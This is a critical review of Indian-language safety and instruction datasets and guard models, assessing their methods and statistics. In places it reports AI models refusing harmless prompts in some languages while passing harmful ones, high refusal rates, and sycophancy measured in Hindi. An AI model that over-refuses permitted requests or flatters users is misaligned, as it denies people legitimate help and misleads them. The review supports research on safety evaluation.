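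Airavata's filter would keep the American answer, just as it would keep a Thanksgiving recipe. Llama 2 would probably not classify the question as toxic, so IndicAlign-Toxic would contain no safe answer to it. This constructed example shows a gap in the method and is not evidence of how any particular assistant responds.

### Guard models adapted for India

Developers can also leave the assistant unchanged and add a guard model, which labels the user's request, the assistant's answer or both as safe or unsafe. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA tried to do more than translate training data for such a model. The team started with an English safety dataset and produced versions in eight other languages, of which Hindi is the only Indian one.

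A language model first separated the examples that depend on a particular culture from those that don't. For instance, it classed a question about how to rob a house as general and a request for another joke about Jews as cultural. A second model, Mixtral-8x22B, then rewrote the cultural examples in English for the target country, changing names, places, festivals, food and clothing but keeping the theme and intent. For India, the joke about Jews might become one about Sardars. Google's translation service then translated the results into Hindi. GPT-4o gave the adaptations for all eight languages an average rating of 3.74 out of 5. Joshi and colleagues noticed that Mixtral sometimes changed little or nothing.

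After the rewriting, a jury of four language models relabelled each example, and the team kept it only if the majority label matched the original. This guards against accidental changes, but it also removes the cases in which culture matters most. The question about a baby's sex, for example, would start with the label "safe". If the jury accounted for Indian law, it would change the label and the team would discard the example; otherwise the example would stay in the data, marked safe for India. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of harms may miss some that are specific to a culture.

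Their paper comes closest in this report to directly testing the complaint about translated harmlessness data. They trained one guard model on translated examples and another on examples that had been adapted first. The scores below are averaged over the languages in each test and range from 0 to 100. They are calculated as 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of flagged items that were harmful and R is the share of harmful items that the model flagged.

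| Test | Translated only | Adapted, then translated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard, requests | 84.84 | 85.58 | +0.74 |
| CultureGuard, answers | 85.46 | 85.56 | +0.10 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, requests | 74.85 | 78.88 | +4.03 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, answers | 71.38 | 70.82 | −0.56 |
| RTP-LX | 90.39 | 89.87 | −0.52 |
| MultiJail | 92.91 | 93.69 | +0.78 |
| XSafety | 59.88 | 62.90 | +3.02 |
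| Aya Red-teaming | 93.81 | 94.90 | +1.09 |
| Average | 81.69 | 82.78 | +1.09 |

The individual scores cast doubt on Joshi and colleagues' claim that the gain of about one point proves cultural adaptation is important. Most of the gain comes from PolyGuardPrompts and XSafety. The adapted data did slightly worse on RTP-LX, which people translated and annotated to capture culture-specific toxicity. Hindi was one of nine languages in the experiment, and no Indian wrote any of the training examples, so the result is weak evidence of what Indian-written data could do.

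In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) extended this work to ten Indian languages. They started from NVIDIA's dataset and used Google's service to translate its general examples from English, and its culturally adapted ones from Hindi, into the other languages. They describe their dataset as culturally grounded and criticise earlier work for relying on Western norms, but a culturally adapted Tamil example may have begun as an American sentence that Mixtral rewrote for India and Google translated into Hindi and then into Tamil.

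The team trained Gemma 3, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google, on about 25,000 examples per language. On a similar 0-to-1 scale, it averaged 0.87 on general requests and 0.85 on culturally adapted ones. For answers, the scores were 0.87 and 0.82. The model scored lower on the cultural material even though it had trained on examples of the same kind. Bramhecha and colleagues conclude that adding culturally adapted data improved the guard, but their tables do not support this. The tables compare one finished model's scores on different parts of the test, rather than the scores of models trained with and without that data.

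Their evidence on over-refusal is even weaker. They report that IndicGuard rejected none of the safe requests in XSTest, an English set of 450 questions, of which 250 are harmless but sound dangerous and the rest are harmful. But they also report that it rejected 58.57 percent of the unsafe requests and had an overall accuracy of 58.67 percent. These figures fit exactly if the team counted 449 questions as unsafe and only one as safe. Something probably went wrong in the scoring, and the perfect result on safe requests appears to rest on a single question.

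### IndicSafe and inconsistent answers

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) is based on Indian harms instead of an American list. Researchers with expertise in the region's society, languages and politics wrote its 500 prompts, drawing on statements from Indian social media, WhatsApp rumours and public arguments about caste and religion. Of the prompts, 330 are harmful and cover caste and gender discrimination, religious hatred, political manipulation, false health claims, conspiracy theories, abuse and instructions for crimes. Another 45 are ambiguous and 125 are harmless, to test whether a model refuses too much.

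The researchers wrote all the IndicSafe prompts in English. Native speakers then translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Urdu, for a total of 6,000 prompts. The translators were told to preserve the intent and avoid literal wording. The subjects are Indian, and the translations are more careful than software would produce. But a slur or veiled threat that works only in Tamil is unlikely to appear in a set first written in English. IndicSafe is also used to test models, not to train them.

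Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave the prompts to ten models, among them GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and three versions of Llama, all from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o labelled 50.5 percent of the 60,000 responses as safe, 18.7 percent as unsafe, 12.4 percent as ambiguous and 18.4 percent as refusals. Grok-3 responded safely 84 percent of the time, while 49.5 percent of the responses from Qwen1.5-7B, a small Chinese model, were unsafe. Claude refused 27 percent of the prompts.

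The main finding is that labels often differed across languages. The question of whether Brahmins are superior to other castes was labeled "unsafe" in English and Hindi, but "safe" or "ambiguous" in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Over 45 percent of the harmful prompts received inconsistent labels across languages. Across all prompts, a model's responses had the same label in every language only 12.8 percent of the time. These two figures probably use different definitions of consistency, because if 55 percent of the 330 harmful prompts had kept one label in every language, overall agreement would have been at least 36 percent.

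The 12.8 percent figure is less bad than it sounds, because the labels must match in all 12 languages and small errors add up. If a model's response in each language had the usual label 84 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would match for only about 12 percent of prompts (0.84¹² ≈ 0.12). Some of those errors would come from GPT-4o, the LLM judge. In a check of 3,000 responses, its agreement with bilingual annotators was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, which is decent but leaves room for many wrong labels.

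Even after allowing for this, the models were clearly less consistent than their developers would want. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri report that some refused harmless prompts in languages with little training data, while others let harmful material pass. This pattern does not fit well with the charge of imported norms. A model that applied an American standard faithfully in every language would give the same wrong answer in Odia as in Hindi. Answers that vary by language suggest that the model applies its standard unevenly, wherever that standard came from. Joshi and colleagues found something similar when they sent harmful requests to general-purpose models. A 4-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA responded safely to 97 percent of them in English and 67 percent in the other eight languages, and most models did worst in Hindi or Japanese. Better translated data might fix much of this inconsistency.

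### How far the two countries share the same harms

Defenders of translation can reply that the most serious harms are the same everywhere. Poisoning, kidnapping, fraud and child abuse are crimes in both India and America, and a Hindi speaker who asks for help with them should get the same refusal as an English speaker. Joshi and colleagues' experiment supports this reply. An existing English guard model, built on the same version of Llama, averaged 64 on their tests. Training on translated data brought the score to almost 82, and adaptation added only one more point, so translation is the first thing for developers with a small budget to pay for.

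The reply is less convincing for harms that have the same name in both countries but take different forms. Every list includes hate speech, but a guard model needs local knowledge to recognise it in a joke about Sardars or a rumour about who slaughtered a cow. Catching or missing such cases has little effect on a model's score in tests that grew out of English lists of harms, so these tests probably understate the value of Indian data.

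Indian and American law also differ on speech. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri consulted the sections of the Indian Penal Code against promoting enmity between communities and deliberately outraging religious feelings, which India's new criminal code keeps. The American constitution protects much of what these sections punish. This does not mean an Indian assistant should refuse everything a prosecutor might object to. Bramhecha and colleagues warn that safety systems can silence satire, scholarship and minority voices, and a strict reading of the religious provisions would have that effect.

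None of these projects trained one copy of a model on translated harmlessness data and another on harmlessness data written by Indians. Bramhecha and colleagues trained their guard on two modest graphics chips through Kaggle, an online service for data scientists, so computing power is not the obstacle. It would be harder to pay people in India to write and judge the examples in several languages, and to look after them while they read abuse. For comparison, Anthropic's regular workforce for HH-RLHF was about 30 people.

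## Instructions written or edited by Indian contributors

Indian contributors have helped make ordinary instruction data in three ways. They typed requests for a model to answer on AI4Bharat's Anudesh website, wrote both requests and answers for the international Aya project, and edited machine-translated examples at Krutrim. The more of each example they wrote, the more Indian the resulting data is.

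### Requests typed by Indian users

Anudesh contributors chatted with Llama 2 while following a task. According to *IndicLLMSuite*, the task set an intent, such as getting a recommendation or a summary; a subject, such as Indian festivals, family relationships, personal finance or physics; and a language. Contributors wrote in English, in an Indian language in its own script or in Latin letters, or in a mixture of an Indian language and English. Sometimes the site set no task and contributors could ask anything. After removing poor requests and personal details, AI4Bharat had about 43,300 examples in 20 languages.

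The requests in Anudesh average 12 words and the answers 149, so the contributors wrote about 8 percent of the text. A model trained on it therefore mainly learns to imitate translated Llama 2 answers.

Llama 2 also received the requests only in English, and translation can remove their Indian context. Suppose a user in Rajasthan asks in Hindi what a *mama* should bring to his niece's wedding. A *mama* is a mother's brother, and by custom he brings the *mayra*, a set of gifts for his sister's family. If the software translates *mama* as "uncle", Llama 2 may well suggest a cheque or something for the couple's kitchen. That suggestion is then translated into Hindi and used as the example answer to a question about a Rajasthani custom.

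Anudesh's requests are more valuable than its answers, which Llama 2 generated. A developer could discard the answers and pay Indian writers for new ones, which would make the examples native data. The requests are still an imperfect guide to what Indians ask, because AI4Bharat chose most of the subjects and most contributors lived in Karnataka, Maharashtra or Tamil Nadu.

AI4Bharat also tried pairing imported requests with Indian answers. It took about 21,000 opening requests that ChatGPT users had shared online, left out those about code and mathematics, and prompted Llama 2 to answer in an Indian context. The answers may well include Indian details such as poha, but their picture of India comes from an American model.

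### Volunteers who wrote both requests and answers

*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection that is much closer to native data. Cohere For AI, the research lab of the Canadian company Cohere, ran a website where volunteers could write new examples, edit existing ones or rate each other's work. Of the 2,997 people who registered, 346 lived in India, more than in any other country.

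The finished dataset has 204,114 examples in 65 languages. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of them from scratch, and another 43,641 are edited versions of volunteers' examples. Together these make up 89 percent of the dataset and are fully native. The rest are edited versions of older material, including 7,757 machine translations. The project kept an edited version if at least five characters had changed, so an edit may only correct one word.

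The Indian languages in the dataset include Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Punjabi, Tamil and Telugu. It also covers Urdu, Nepali and Sindhi, which India shares with its neighbours, so some of those contributors probably live in Pakistan or Nepal. Malagasy, the language of Madagascar, has the most examples of any language, with 14,597, so every Indian language has fewer. By comparison, Airavata's developers had 152,457 examples in Hindi alone.

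The median language had 15 contributors, but in 12 languages five or fewer people supplied all the examples. Hindi, Tamil and Nepali are among the languages where the work was most evenly spread. One person supplied all the Sindhi examples, so a model trained on them would pick up that person's opinions and turns of phrase along with the language.

The organisers encouraged volunteers to write about their own culture, history and region, and some did. A Malay speaker explained *nasi lemak*, a dish of rice cooked in coconut milk, and an Igbo speaker described the new yam festival. The Tamil example that Singh and colleagues print is also native data, but only its language is Indian. The question is what artificial intelligence is, and the answer closely resembles the English definition in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

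The organisers' preferences also shaped the answers. Volunteers earned two points for a new example and up to three for reviewing and editing an existing one. Halfway through, the project introduced a quality score and urged people to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs, and the answers grew markedly longer. Some volunteers misunderstood the task. One person who made 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Arabic split passages into a beginning and a continuation, without including a request.

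The Aya Dataset is easily confused with the much larger Aya Collection, which has 513 million examples, most of them from templates or machine translation. A developer who reports using "Aya" may therefore have used mostly templated or machine-translated data. Krutrim's team, for instance, lists the Aya Collection among its sources.

### Translated examples with Indian editors

Rachamalla and colleagues at Krutrim published two Pragyaan datasets in October 2025. Pragyaan-IT has 22,500 instruction examples and Pragyaan-Align has 100,000 preference pairs, both in ten Indian languages. The team drew on 57 existing datasets. For some examples, a language model translated English requests and answers from these datasets. For others, a model wrote new English requests modeled on a few samples, a method known as Self-Instruct, then answered them in English and translated the result. In both cases,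 50 in-house annotators then edited the text.

Many of the new requests were about Indian culture. Krutrim instructed the model to cover lesser-known foods, clothes and rituals from different states and religions, and to make some questions hard enough to need a short essay in reply. These requests are more like quiz questions than the usual requests to an assistant, such as help with a letter to the landlord.

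Much of the editing concerned language. Krutrim told the translating model to make "no changes beyond accurate word-for-word translation", but its guidelines told annotators to avoid literal phrasing, so they had to undo some of the literal phrasing the model had been asked to produce. Some examples would have been useless without the annotators' edits. One English grammar exercise asks the user to correct "I have took the medicines". A good translator would turn this into correct Hindi, leaving nothing to correct, so the guidelines call for a new mistake and suggest *main dava khata*, which lacks its final verb.

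The guidelines also required annotators to reject stereotypes about caste, gender and religion, and to keep answers on politics and religion neutral and balanced. Anthropic had largely left such judgments to its crowdworkers, whereas Krutrim's annotators applied the company's rules. The dataset's positions on contested questions therefore reflect Krutrim's policy more than the views of the 50 people who edited it.

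Before editing, the annotators rated a small sample of the raw output from 1 to 5. The translations' grammar scores were highest in Telugu, Hindi and Punjabi, at about 3.6. The model's English answers about Indian culture scored 5 for relevance and almost as high for completeness. This suggests that the raw text needed more correction for grammar than for Indian subject matter. The ratings don't show that the answers were correct, or that the model would use Indian context when a question didn't mention India.

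Pragyaan's examples fall into several cells of the grid of requests and answers. If an annotator only corrected a verb ending, the example is still translated data. If the annotator replaced pancakes with idli in the answer, the example has an imported request and an Indian answer. Annotators could also write a new request and answer, which would be fully native.

### Three levels of Indian context

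Rachamalla and colleagues label every example by how Indian its content is, and illustrate the levels with breakfast. "IC" stands for Indian context.

| Level | Request | Answer | Share of Pragyaan-IT | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC-1 | Suggest some breakfast items | Pancakes, cereal, toast, scrambled eggs | 32.0% | 7,200 |
| IC-2 | Suggest some breakfast items | Idli, dosa, paratha, poha | 10.2% | 2,300 |
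| IC-3 | Suggest some Indian breakfast items | Much the same as IC-2 | 57.8% | 13,000 |

The high share of IC-3 examples is good for teaching a model facts about India, but their prompts already specify the Indian context, as in a request for an "Indian breakfast". The complaint about oatmeal concerns users who ask for breakfast without saying where they live. IC-2 examples train a model to answer as if such users are Indian, and Pragyaan-IT has only about 230 of them per language.

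It is also odd to describe the IC-1 answer as culturally neutral, as Rachamalla and colleagues do, since pancakes and cereal are an American breakfast. Training on both levels would teach the model both answers to the same request. If n₁ examples answer with pancakes and n₂ with idli, the instruction-tuning loss is lowest when the model gives idli a probability of

n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

If IC-1 and IC-2 are mixed in the same proportions as in Pragyaan-IT, the figure is 24 percent. The share of examples that actually conflict is surely smaller, because many IC-1 examples must be about subjects such as mathematics or grammar, where there is no separate Indian answer. Even so, a team that wants Indian defaults should not keep examples like the pancakes.

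When an example did not fit its label, annotators could change the label instead of the text, so an IC-3 label does not prove that anyone rewrote the example. Some of the dataset's counts also disagree. About 24 percent of Pragyaan-IT is in the multi-turn conversation category, but only 8 percent of the examples have more than one turn.

Pragyaan's list of tasks may be a better reason to value it than the 57.8 percent figure. The list includes tasks that few American contributors would think of, such as puzzles about Indian family relationships, questions about Indian states and politicians, and requests for Sanskrit mottos, festival greetings and names for buildings.

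### What Krutrim's pilot measured

To find out whether the data improves a model, the team trained two assistants on Pragyaan-Align: Krutrim-2, the company's own model with 12 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It minimises

−E[log σ(β(log(π(a | x)/π₀(a | x)) − log(π(b | x)/π₀(b | x))))]

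Here a is the preferred answer to request x and b is the rejected one. π₀ is the model before this training and π is the model as it learns. σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^−z), the same curve that Anthropic's preference model uses. The constant β, which the team set to 0.3, controls how closely π stays to π₀. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The formula is the same whether the preferred answer is better because of its grammar, its length or its knowledge of India.

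An LLM judge then scored answers from before and after training against reference answers from Updesh, a dataset largely generated or translated by models. It labeled both answers bad if each scored below 2 out of 5.

| Result after training | Krutrim-2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 31.7% | 35.0% |
| Drew | 28.6% | 27.9% |
| Lost | 29.9% | 26.1% |
| Both bad | 9.8% | 11.0% |

Rachamalla and colleagues report that the trained Krutrim-2 won or drew 60.4 percent of the comparisons and lost 29.9 percent, and they call the data promising. But nearly half of the 60.4 percent were draws, and the model won only slightly more often than it lost. The percentages fit a test of about 900 questions, which would mean roughly 285 wins and 269 losses. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that wide about half the time, so the pilot is no evidence that the training improved Krutrim-2.

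Llama 3 did better, with about 315 wins to 235 losses, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper gives Llama 3's combined share of wins and draws as 61.1 percent in one place, but the detailed figures add up to 62.9 percent. Someone may have swapped the draws and losses, but Llama 3 is ahead either way.

Even the gain for Llama 3 can't be attributed to Indian content, because the team compared each model before and after training but did not train another copy on the same number of plain translations. Any decent set of preference pairs in ten Indian languages might have helped a model that Meta built mainly for English. The 57.8 percent figure is not relevant to this result, because it describes Pragyaan-IT, and the pilot used Pragyaan-Align.

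The answers in a preference pair don't necessarily differ in culture either. In a Marathi example that the team published, a user's colleagues have complained that the user is blunt. The preferred answer lists seven tips, such as starting on a positive note and softening one's tone of voice, which would suit an American office as well as an Indian one.

The judge's instructions list criteria for ten kinds of task, such as logic for reasoning and practicality for advice. None of them mentions India, so the judge wasn't scoring cultural fit. If the Updesh answer had suggested toast for breakfast, a model that suggested poha might have lost marks.

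*Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) includes the kind of control that the pilot lacks, although it concerns a test of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't) and not training data. Two annotators edited 50 Hindi prompts to suit Indian life, and a bilingual annotator separately translated the English prompts literally. The literal translations can be compared with the English prompts to show the effect of language, and with the edited prompts to show the effect of cultural setting. The study concludes that cultural adaptation drives the difference in sycophancy, though 50 prompts is a small sample.

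Krutrim could run a similar experiment on training data. It would train one copy of a model on the raw translations, another on versions with only the grammar corrected, and a third on versions adapted to Indian life, all from the same English examples. The annotators have already done much of the work required.

### Indian collections from 2026

Models wrote most of two Indian collections released in 2026, and people had a smaller part than at Krutrim. *One Instruction Does Not Fit All* (2026) pairs descriptions of imaginary Indian users with requests that each might make, to test whether software can match them up. GPT-4o mini wrote the pairs in English, and a translation model put them into 12 Indian languages. Two native speakers per language then checked a sample of 150 pairs. They could catch bad translations, but an American model had already generated the requests attributed to Indian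 users such as farmers and shopkeepers.

*IKS-Instruct* (Singaravelu, Muruganantham and colleagues, 2026) describes 24,795 examples for teaching "Indian Knowledge Systems", a term that India's education policy uses for traditional learning. The team, from the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, covered English and six Indian languages, including Sanskrit. The examples draw on works such as the *Bhagavad Gita* and the *Thirukkural*, a Tamil book of couplets on ethics, and link them to the school curriculum. A large NVIDIA model wrote the largest share of the examples, so most of the collection probably belongs with the model-written data on the grid, even though its subjects are Indian and the project was run in Delhi.

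The model needed close supervision. Before filtering, 67 percent of its worked solutions demonstrating the arithmetic shortcuts known as Vedic mathematics contained errors. A dataset made in India can also repeat a popular Indian misconception as easily as an American dataset repeats American habits. Although these shortcuts are called Vedic, they come from a book published in 1965, and scholars have not found them in the Vedas.

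The best model trained on IKS-Instruct has 7 billion parameters and received a median score of 6.39 from a panel of five LLM judges. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano, a general-purpose model without this training, scored 6.54. Singaravelu and colleagues stress that their model is much cheaper to run, and that its base model scored close to zero on the measures of traditional knowledge. The best model was trained on an earlier version of the dataset with 13,882 examples, and cutting the dataset to 7,130 cleaner examples did not raise the score.

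## Instructions generated from Indian source texts

A language model that writes about Indian life from memory may invent facts. Developers can reduce that risk by having the model write examples based on an Indian source text. These examples are called grounded synthetic data, and the largest Indian collection of them is part of Microsoft's Updesh, which has about 9.5 million examples in 13 Indian languages and English. *The Role of Synthetic Data in Multilingual, Multi-Cultural AI Systems* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) concludes from work on Updesh that effective multilingual AI requires culturally grounded data, but the paper's experiments support a weaker conclusion.

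### What Updesh contains

Chitale and colleagues translated about 7.3 million of Updesh's examples, or 77 percent of the total, from two English datasets that Microsoft had already released, because they regard reasoning as largely independent of language and culture. School arithmetic, algebra and geometry problems are the largest group, with about 200,000 in each language. Other groups include multiple-choice questions, brain-teasers and rough estimation questions, such as how many piano tuners work in a city.

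Llama-3.1-405B translated these examples selectively, as it did in NVIDIA's experiments. To check the translations, the team scored back-translations with chrF, an older version of chrF++ that compares sequences of characters but not of words. Hindi averaged 84 on analytical puzzles and 64 on mathematics. Odia averaged only 43 on reading comprehension, so the smaller languages again got rougher translations.

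Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, generated the other 2.15 million examples from Wikipedia pages. The team had compared its output with Llama's by hand and judged Qwen better at following complex instructions. The examples include inferences from passages, explanations of cause and effect, answers to questions that combine several parts of a text, stories, summaries, translations and conversations between characters. They also include questions and answers about Indian culture, about 26,800 per language before filtering and 374,000 in all afterwards. These make up 17 percent of the grounded part and 4 percent of Updesh.

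### From an article to a question and answer

The team found pages about culture by starting from two Wikipedia categories, "Culture of India" and "Culture of India by state or union territory", and following their subcategories two or three levels down. One branch might lead through the culture of Bihar to an article on Madhubani, the folk painting that Airavata described as abstract art. The example below is invented but follows the team's steps.

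Suppose one paragraph of the article is about women who painted the walls of their homes for weddings, and a later one is about the drought of the late 1960s, when a government board encouraged the women to paint on paper and sell the paintings.

1. Qwen receives the article and writes a question that needs both paragraphs: why did Madhubani painters start using paper, and how did this change the purpose of their work?
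2. Qwen then receives the question, reasons through it step by step and writes an answer from the article. Families had lost their farm income and the board offered them a market, so an art made for household rituals also became a trade.
3. Automatic filters look for faults in the text. They removed only about 0.3 percent of the cultural items.

For creative writing, Qwen works in the opposite order, first turning the article into a story and then writing a request that could have prompted it.

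Updesh adapts this method from instruction backtranslation, in which a model generates a request that an existing web page would answer. A person has usually written that page, whereas in Updesh Qwen writes both the request and the answer. Wikipedia's volunteer editors therefore contribute the facts but not the wording, the tone or the choice of questions.

Those facts are still valuable. Airavata had to answer without a source text, whereas Qwen has the article to work from. It is less clear how many of the facts a model learns from training on Updesh. One of the team's quality criteria is whether an answer stays faithful to "the provided context", which suggests that at least some requests include the source passage. Training on such requests teaches a model to find facts in a text, but the model may not be able to recall them when a user asks about Madhubani without pasting in an article.

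The team says the source pages were in the target language, but some of the cultural ones probably weren't. Odia Wikipedia has only about 20,000 articles in total, too few to supply 26,800 different pages on Indian culture. English also has about as many cultural items as the average Indian language. Either Qwen wrote several items from one page, or the team used a single list of subjects and gave Qwen an English article where no Odia one existed.

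### AI4Bharat's earlier conversations

AI4Bharat had tried a similar method in 2024, when the open models available to it wrote poorly in Indian languages. *IndicLLMSuite* describes two sets of conversations based on English Wikipedia's articles about India. The team translated both sets into 14 Indian languages. The two sets contain 346,000 conversations, about three quarters of IndicAlign's general instruction data excluding the dictionary exercises.

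For the smaller set, Wiki-Conv, the team cut articles into passages of about 1,000 words and asked Llama 2 to write a whole conversation about each. The team also used the boxes of key facts that appear beside many articles. The prompt required the assistant to answer from the text. The answers average only 11 words, so most of these conversations must resemble a quiz.

Each Wiki-Chat conversation comes from several calls to a model. The first call lists five reasons why someone might want to discuss the passage. The second writes the user's opening message, the third writes the assistant's reply, and the fourth writes the user's next message. Conversations have one to five exchanges, and the replies average 228 words. Llama 2 wrote some of the conversations and Mixtral, a French model, wrote the others. The team told the model playing the user not to mention the passage, so a system trained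 on Wiki-Chat has to answer without being given a text, as an assistant normally does.

The models were not very good at writing user messages. They sometimes began with "Sure! Here is something a user may ask", or wrote an instruction to ask the assistant about the benefits of hydrogen peroxide instead of asking the question. The team had to remove such messages. Most of the remaining requests seek information, as expected when every conversation starts from an encyclopedia.

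Microsoft used a later model, Qwen, that could write directly in the Indian language. This avoids translation mistakes such as rendering a film "franchise" as the right to vote. Qwen's Hindi could still sound unnatural, though, if its sentences followed English patterns.

AI4Bharat had the richer source in English Wikipedia. *IndicLLMSuite* counts 5,180 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of English on Wikipedia and its sister sites, compared with 65 million of Hindi, 10 million of Assamese and 5 million of Punjabi. Updesh started most of its tasks with 16,384 documents per language. Dividing the 5 million Punjabi tokens among that many documents would give each about 300, or a paragraph or two. English Wikipedia may well have more on Punjab than Punjabi Wikipedia does, but its editors write for readers everywhere and have to explain things a Punjabi reader already knows.

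Krutrim has also generated 540 billion tokens of synthetic text for training base models in Indian languages, as Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues report in *BhashaKritika*.

### What the quality checks found

Microsoft hired 15 native speakers through an outside company to rate samples of Updesh. They came from eight Indian states, and all had university degrees. They rated each example on several criteria, from three for creative writing to six for conversations, so the 10,000 ratings probably cover about 2,000 examples. The raters mostly gave top marks. In a check of 500 examples, they flagged only one for problematic content.

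With 15 raters for 13 languages, most languages must have had only one or two. A Tamil speaker from Chennai may judge grammar well, but can't tell the team how Tamil speakers in general would react to an example.

GPT-4o also rated the data. It agreed with the human raters 96 to 98 percent of the time on toxicity, but only 45 to 60 percent of the time on finer points such as fluency and whether a character stayed consistent through a conversation. The toxicity figure, which Chitale and colleagues present as strong agreement, gives little idea of whether GPT-4o would notice a slur in Telugu, because the data contained almost nothing toxic. If people flag 0.2 percent of examples, a judge that approved every example without reading it would agree with them 99.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o's low agreement on fluency is a more serious problem, because the team later relied on the model to compare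 finished assistants.

### Training on each part separately

The team trained the base models Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion) on Updesh. For comparison, it trained other copies of them on IndicAlign, on a sample of the Aya Collection, and on Bactrian-X, which consists of requests translated from two English sets.

The 2025 paper says that Updesh "dominates across tasks and models". In the abstract of the version published in July 2026, Chitale and colleagues claim significant gains on tests where the model has to write text, but describe the results on tests of understanding only as competitive. They found the largest improvements in languages with small or medium amounts of data.

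The team also trained separate copies on the translated and grounded parts of Updesh to see what each contributed. The scores below are averages over several tests.

| Training data | Llama 3.1, understanding | Llama 3.1, generation | Phi-4, understanding | Phi-4, generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.64 | 12.69 | 56.21 | 28.58 |
| Translated part | 41.53 | 8.18 | 56.79 | 1.80 |
| Grounded part | 48.48 | 19.73 | 59.18 | 32.04 |
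| Both parts | 43.97 | 32.28 | 59.20 | 32.69 |

Chitale and colleagues conclude that generating data from Indian texts is "superior to naive translation". As evidence, they cite a fall of 37.06 points in Phi-4's generation score when it was trained only on the translated part of the data. That figure must be a mistake, because Phi-4 scored only 32.69 points when trained on both parts. The fall in the table is about 31 points, which is still very large.

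The content of the generation tests probably explains most of it. Four of the five test translation, and the fifth tests summarising. The grounded part of Updesh teaches both skills, with nearly 30,000 translation examples and 16,000 summaries per language, and it has more translation examples than cultural ones. The translated part teaches neither skill, because it consists of already translated puzzles, sums, classification tasks and reading questions.

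Phi-4 scored 28.58 before this training and 1.80 after training on the translated part. Three passes through millions of puzzles probably taught it to treat every prompt as a puzzle, so it began reasoning or picking an option when it should have translated a sentence. A lack of Indian content can't explain the drop, since Phi-4 hadn't seen the grounded data when it scored 28.58 either. It might have scored far better if the translated data had included translation and summarising tasks.

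Adding the translated data to the grounded data also raised Llama's generation score, from 19.73 to 32.28. The team suggests that translated text helps a model translate, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama scored only 8.18 when trained on that text alone. The reasoning examples seem to help once other examples have taught the model what a translation task requires.

The evidence for the grounded data is stronger on the understanding tests. Models trained on it beat those trained on the translated part by 7 points for Llama and 2.4 for Phi-4, with less than a third as many examples. Adding the translated part lowered Llama's score by 4.5 points and barely changed Phi-4's. Grounding may not be the cause of this advantage, because the two parts also differ in their tasks, in the models that generated them and in whether the text was first written in English. Several of the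 tests are also Indian-language versions of general exams, where knowing about Madhubani would rarely help.

A fairer experiment would keep the tasks and the model that writes the examples the same. Qwen could write one set of Hindi examples from articles about Bihar and another from articles about Kansas, with equal numbers of questions, stories and summaries in each. Any difference between models trained on the two sets would come from the source texts. A third set, written in English from the Bihar articles and then translated into Hindi, would show whether it matters which language the examples are first written in.

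### The ranking on Indian users' questions

Questions from Indian users bear more directly on the complaint about foreign assumptions. The team collected 4,399 of them in 11 languages, using the method of Samiksha, a test that draws on Indian communities. Seven versions of Phi-4 answered the questions, and GPT-4o chose the better answer in 91,982 pairwise comparisons. The answers appeared in random order to reduce the effect of any bias towards the first one.

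The team ranked the models by Elo rating, a system that chess organisations use. If two models have ratings A and B, the expected score of the first is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

After the comparison, its rating changes from A to

A + K(S − E)

S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of each adjustment. Beating a highly rated model therefore earns more points than beating a weak one.

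| Training data | Elo rating | Won | Lost | Drew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updesh, texts of up to 32,000 tokens | 1696 | 71.1% | 26.1% | 2.8% |
| IndicAlign | 1659 | 66.9% | 30.6% | 2.5% |
| Updesh, texts of up to 64,000 tokens | 1607 | 61.8% | 33.9% | 4.2% |
| Updesh, translated part | 1537 | 46.4% | 46.9% | 6.8% |
| Updesh, grounded part | 1483 | 52.1% | 42.4% | 5.5% |
| Bactrian-X | 1311 | 26.2% | 67.9% | 5.9% |
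| Aya Collection | 1208 | 8.8% | 85.2% | 6.0% |

The model trained on the grounded part won more often and lost less often than the model trained on the translated part, but it had a lower rating. The rating alone would count against the paper's recommendation of grounding. Easier opponents can't explain the grounded model's better record, because each model took part in about 26,000 comparisons and every pair seems to have been compared almost equally often.

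The likely cause is that the team updated the ratings as the comparisons went along, so the last few hundred results counted for more than earlier ones. With K at 32, a common choice, a model's rating would typically drift by about 50 points in either direction even if its quality never changed, and the gap between the two models is only 54 points. Fitting the ratings to all the results at once, assuming every pair met equally often, puts the grounded model about 35 points ahead of the translated one.

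In GPT-4o's comparisons, the grounded part of Updesh did only modestly better, winning 52 percent compared with 46 percent for the other part. Halving the maximum length of the training texts, a technical setting unrelated to India, made a bigger difference, raising the full Updesh model's share of wins from 62 to 71 percent.

IndicAlign's second place is harder to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. All of its conversations were translated from English, yet the model trained on them beat the standard Updesh model and trailed only the version with shorter texts. However, much of IndicAlign is about India because of the Wikipedia conversations. The two lowest-ranked sets are also largely translations but lack that Indian focus. This pattern suggests that Indian subject matter helps and that it keeps at least some of its benefit when translated from English.

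Even that is tentative. Language model judges tend to favour long answers, and many answers in the Aya Collection are short because they come from templates, so Aya's very poor result may partly reflect length. The judge was also GPT-4o, whose fluency ratings often differed from those of native speakers. Chitale and colleagues acknowledge that human judges would give a better picture and leave this to future work.

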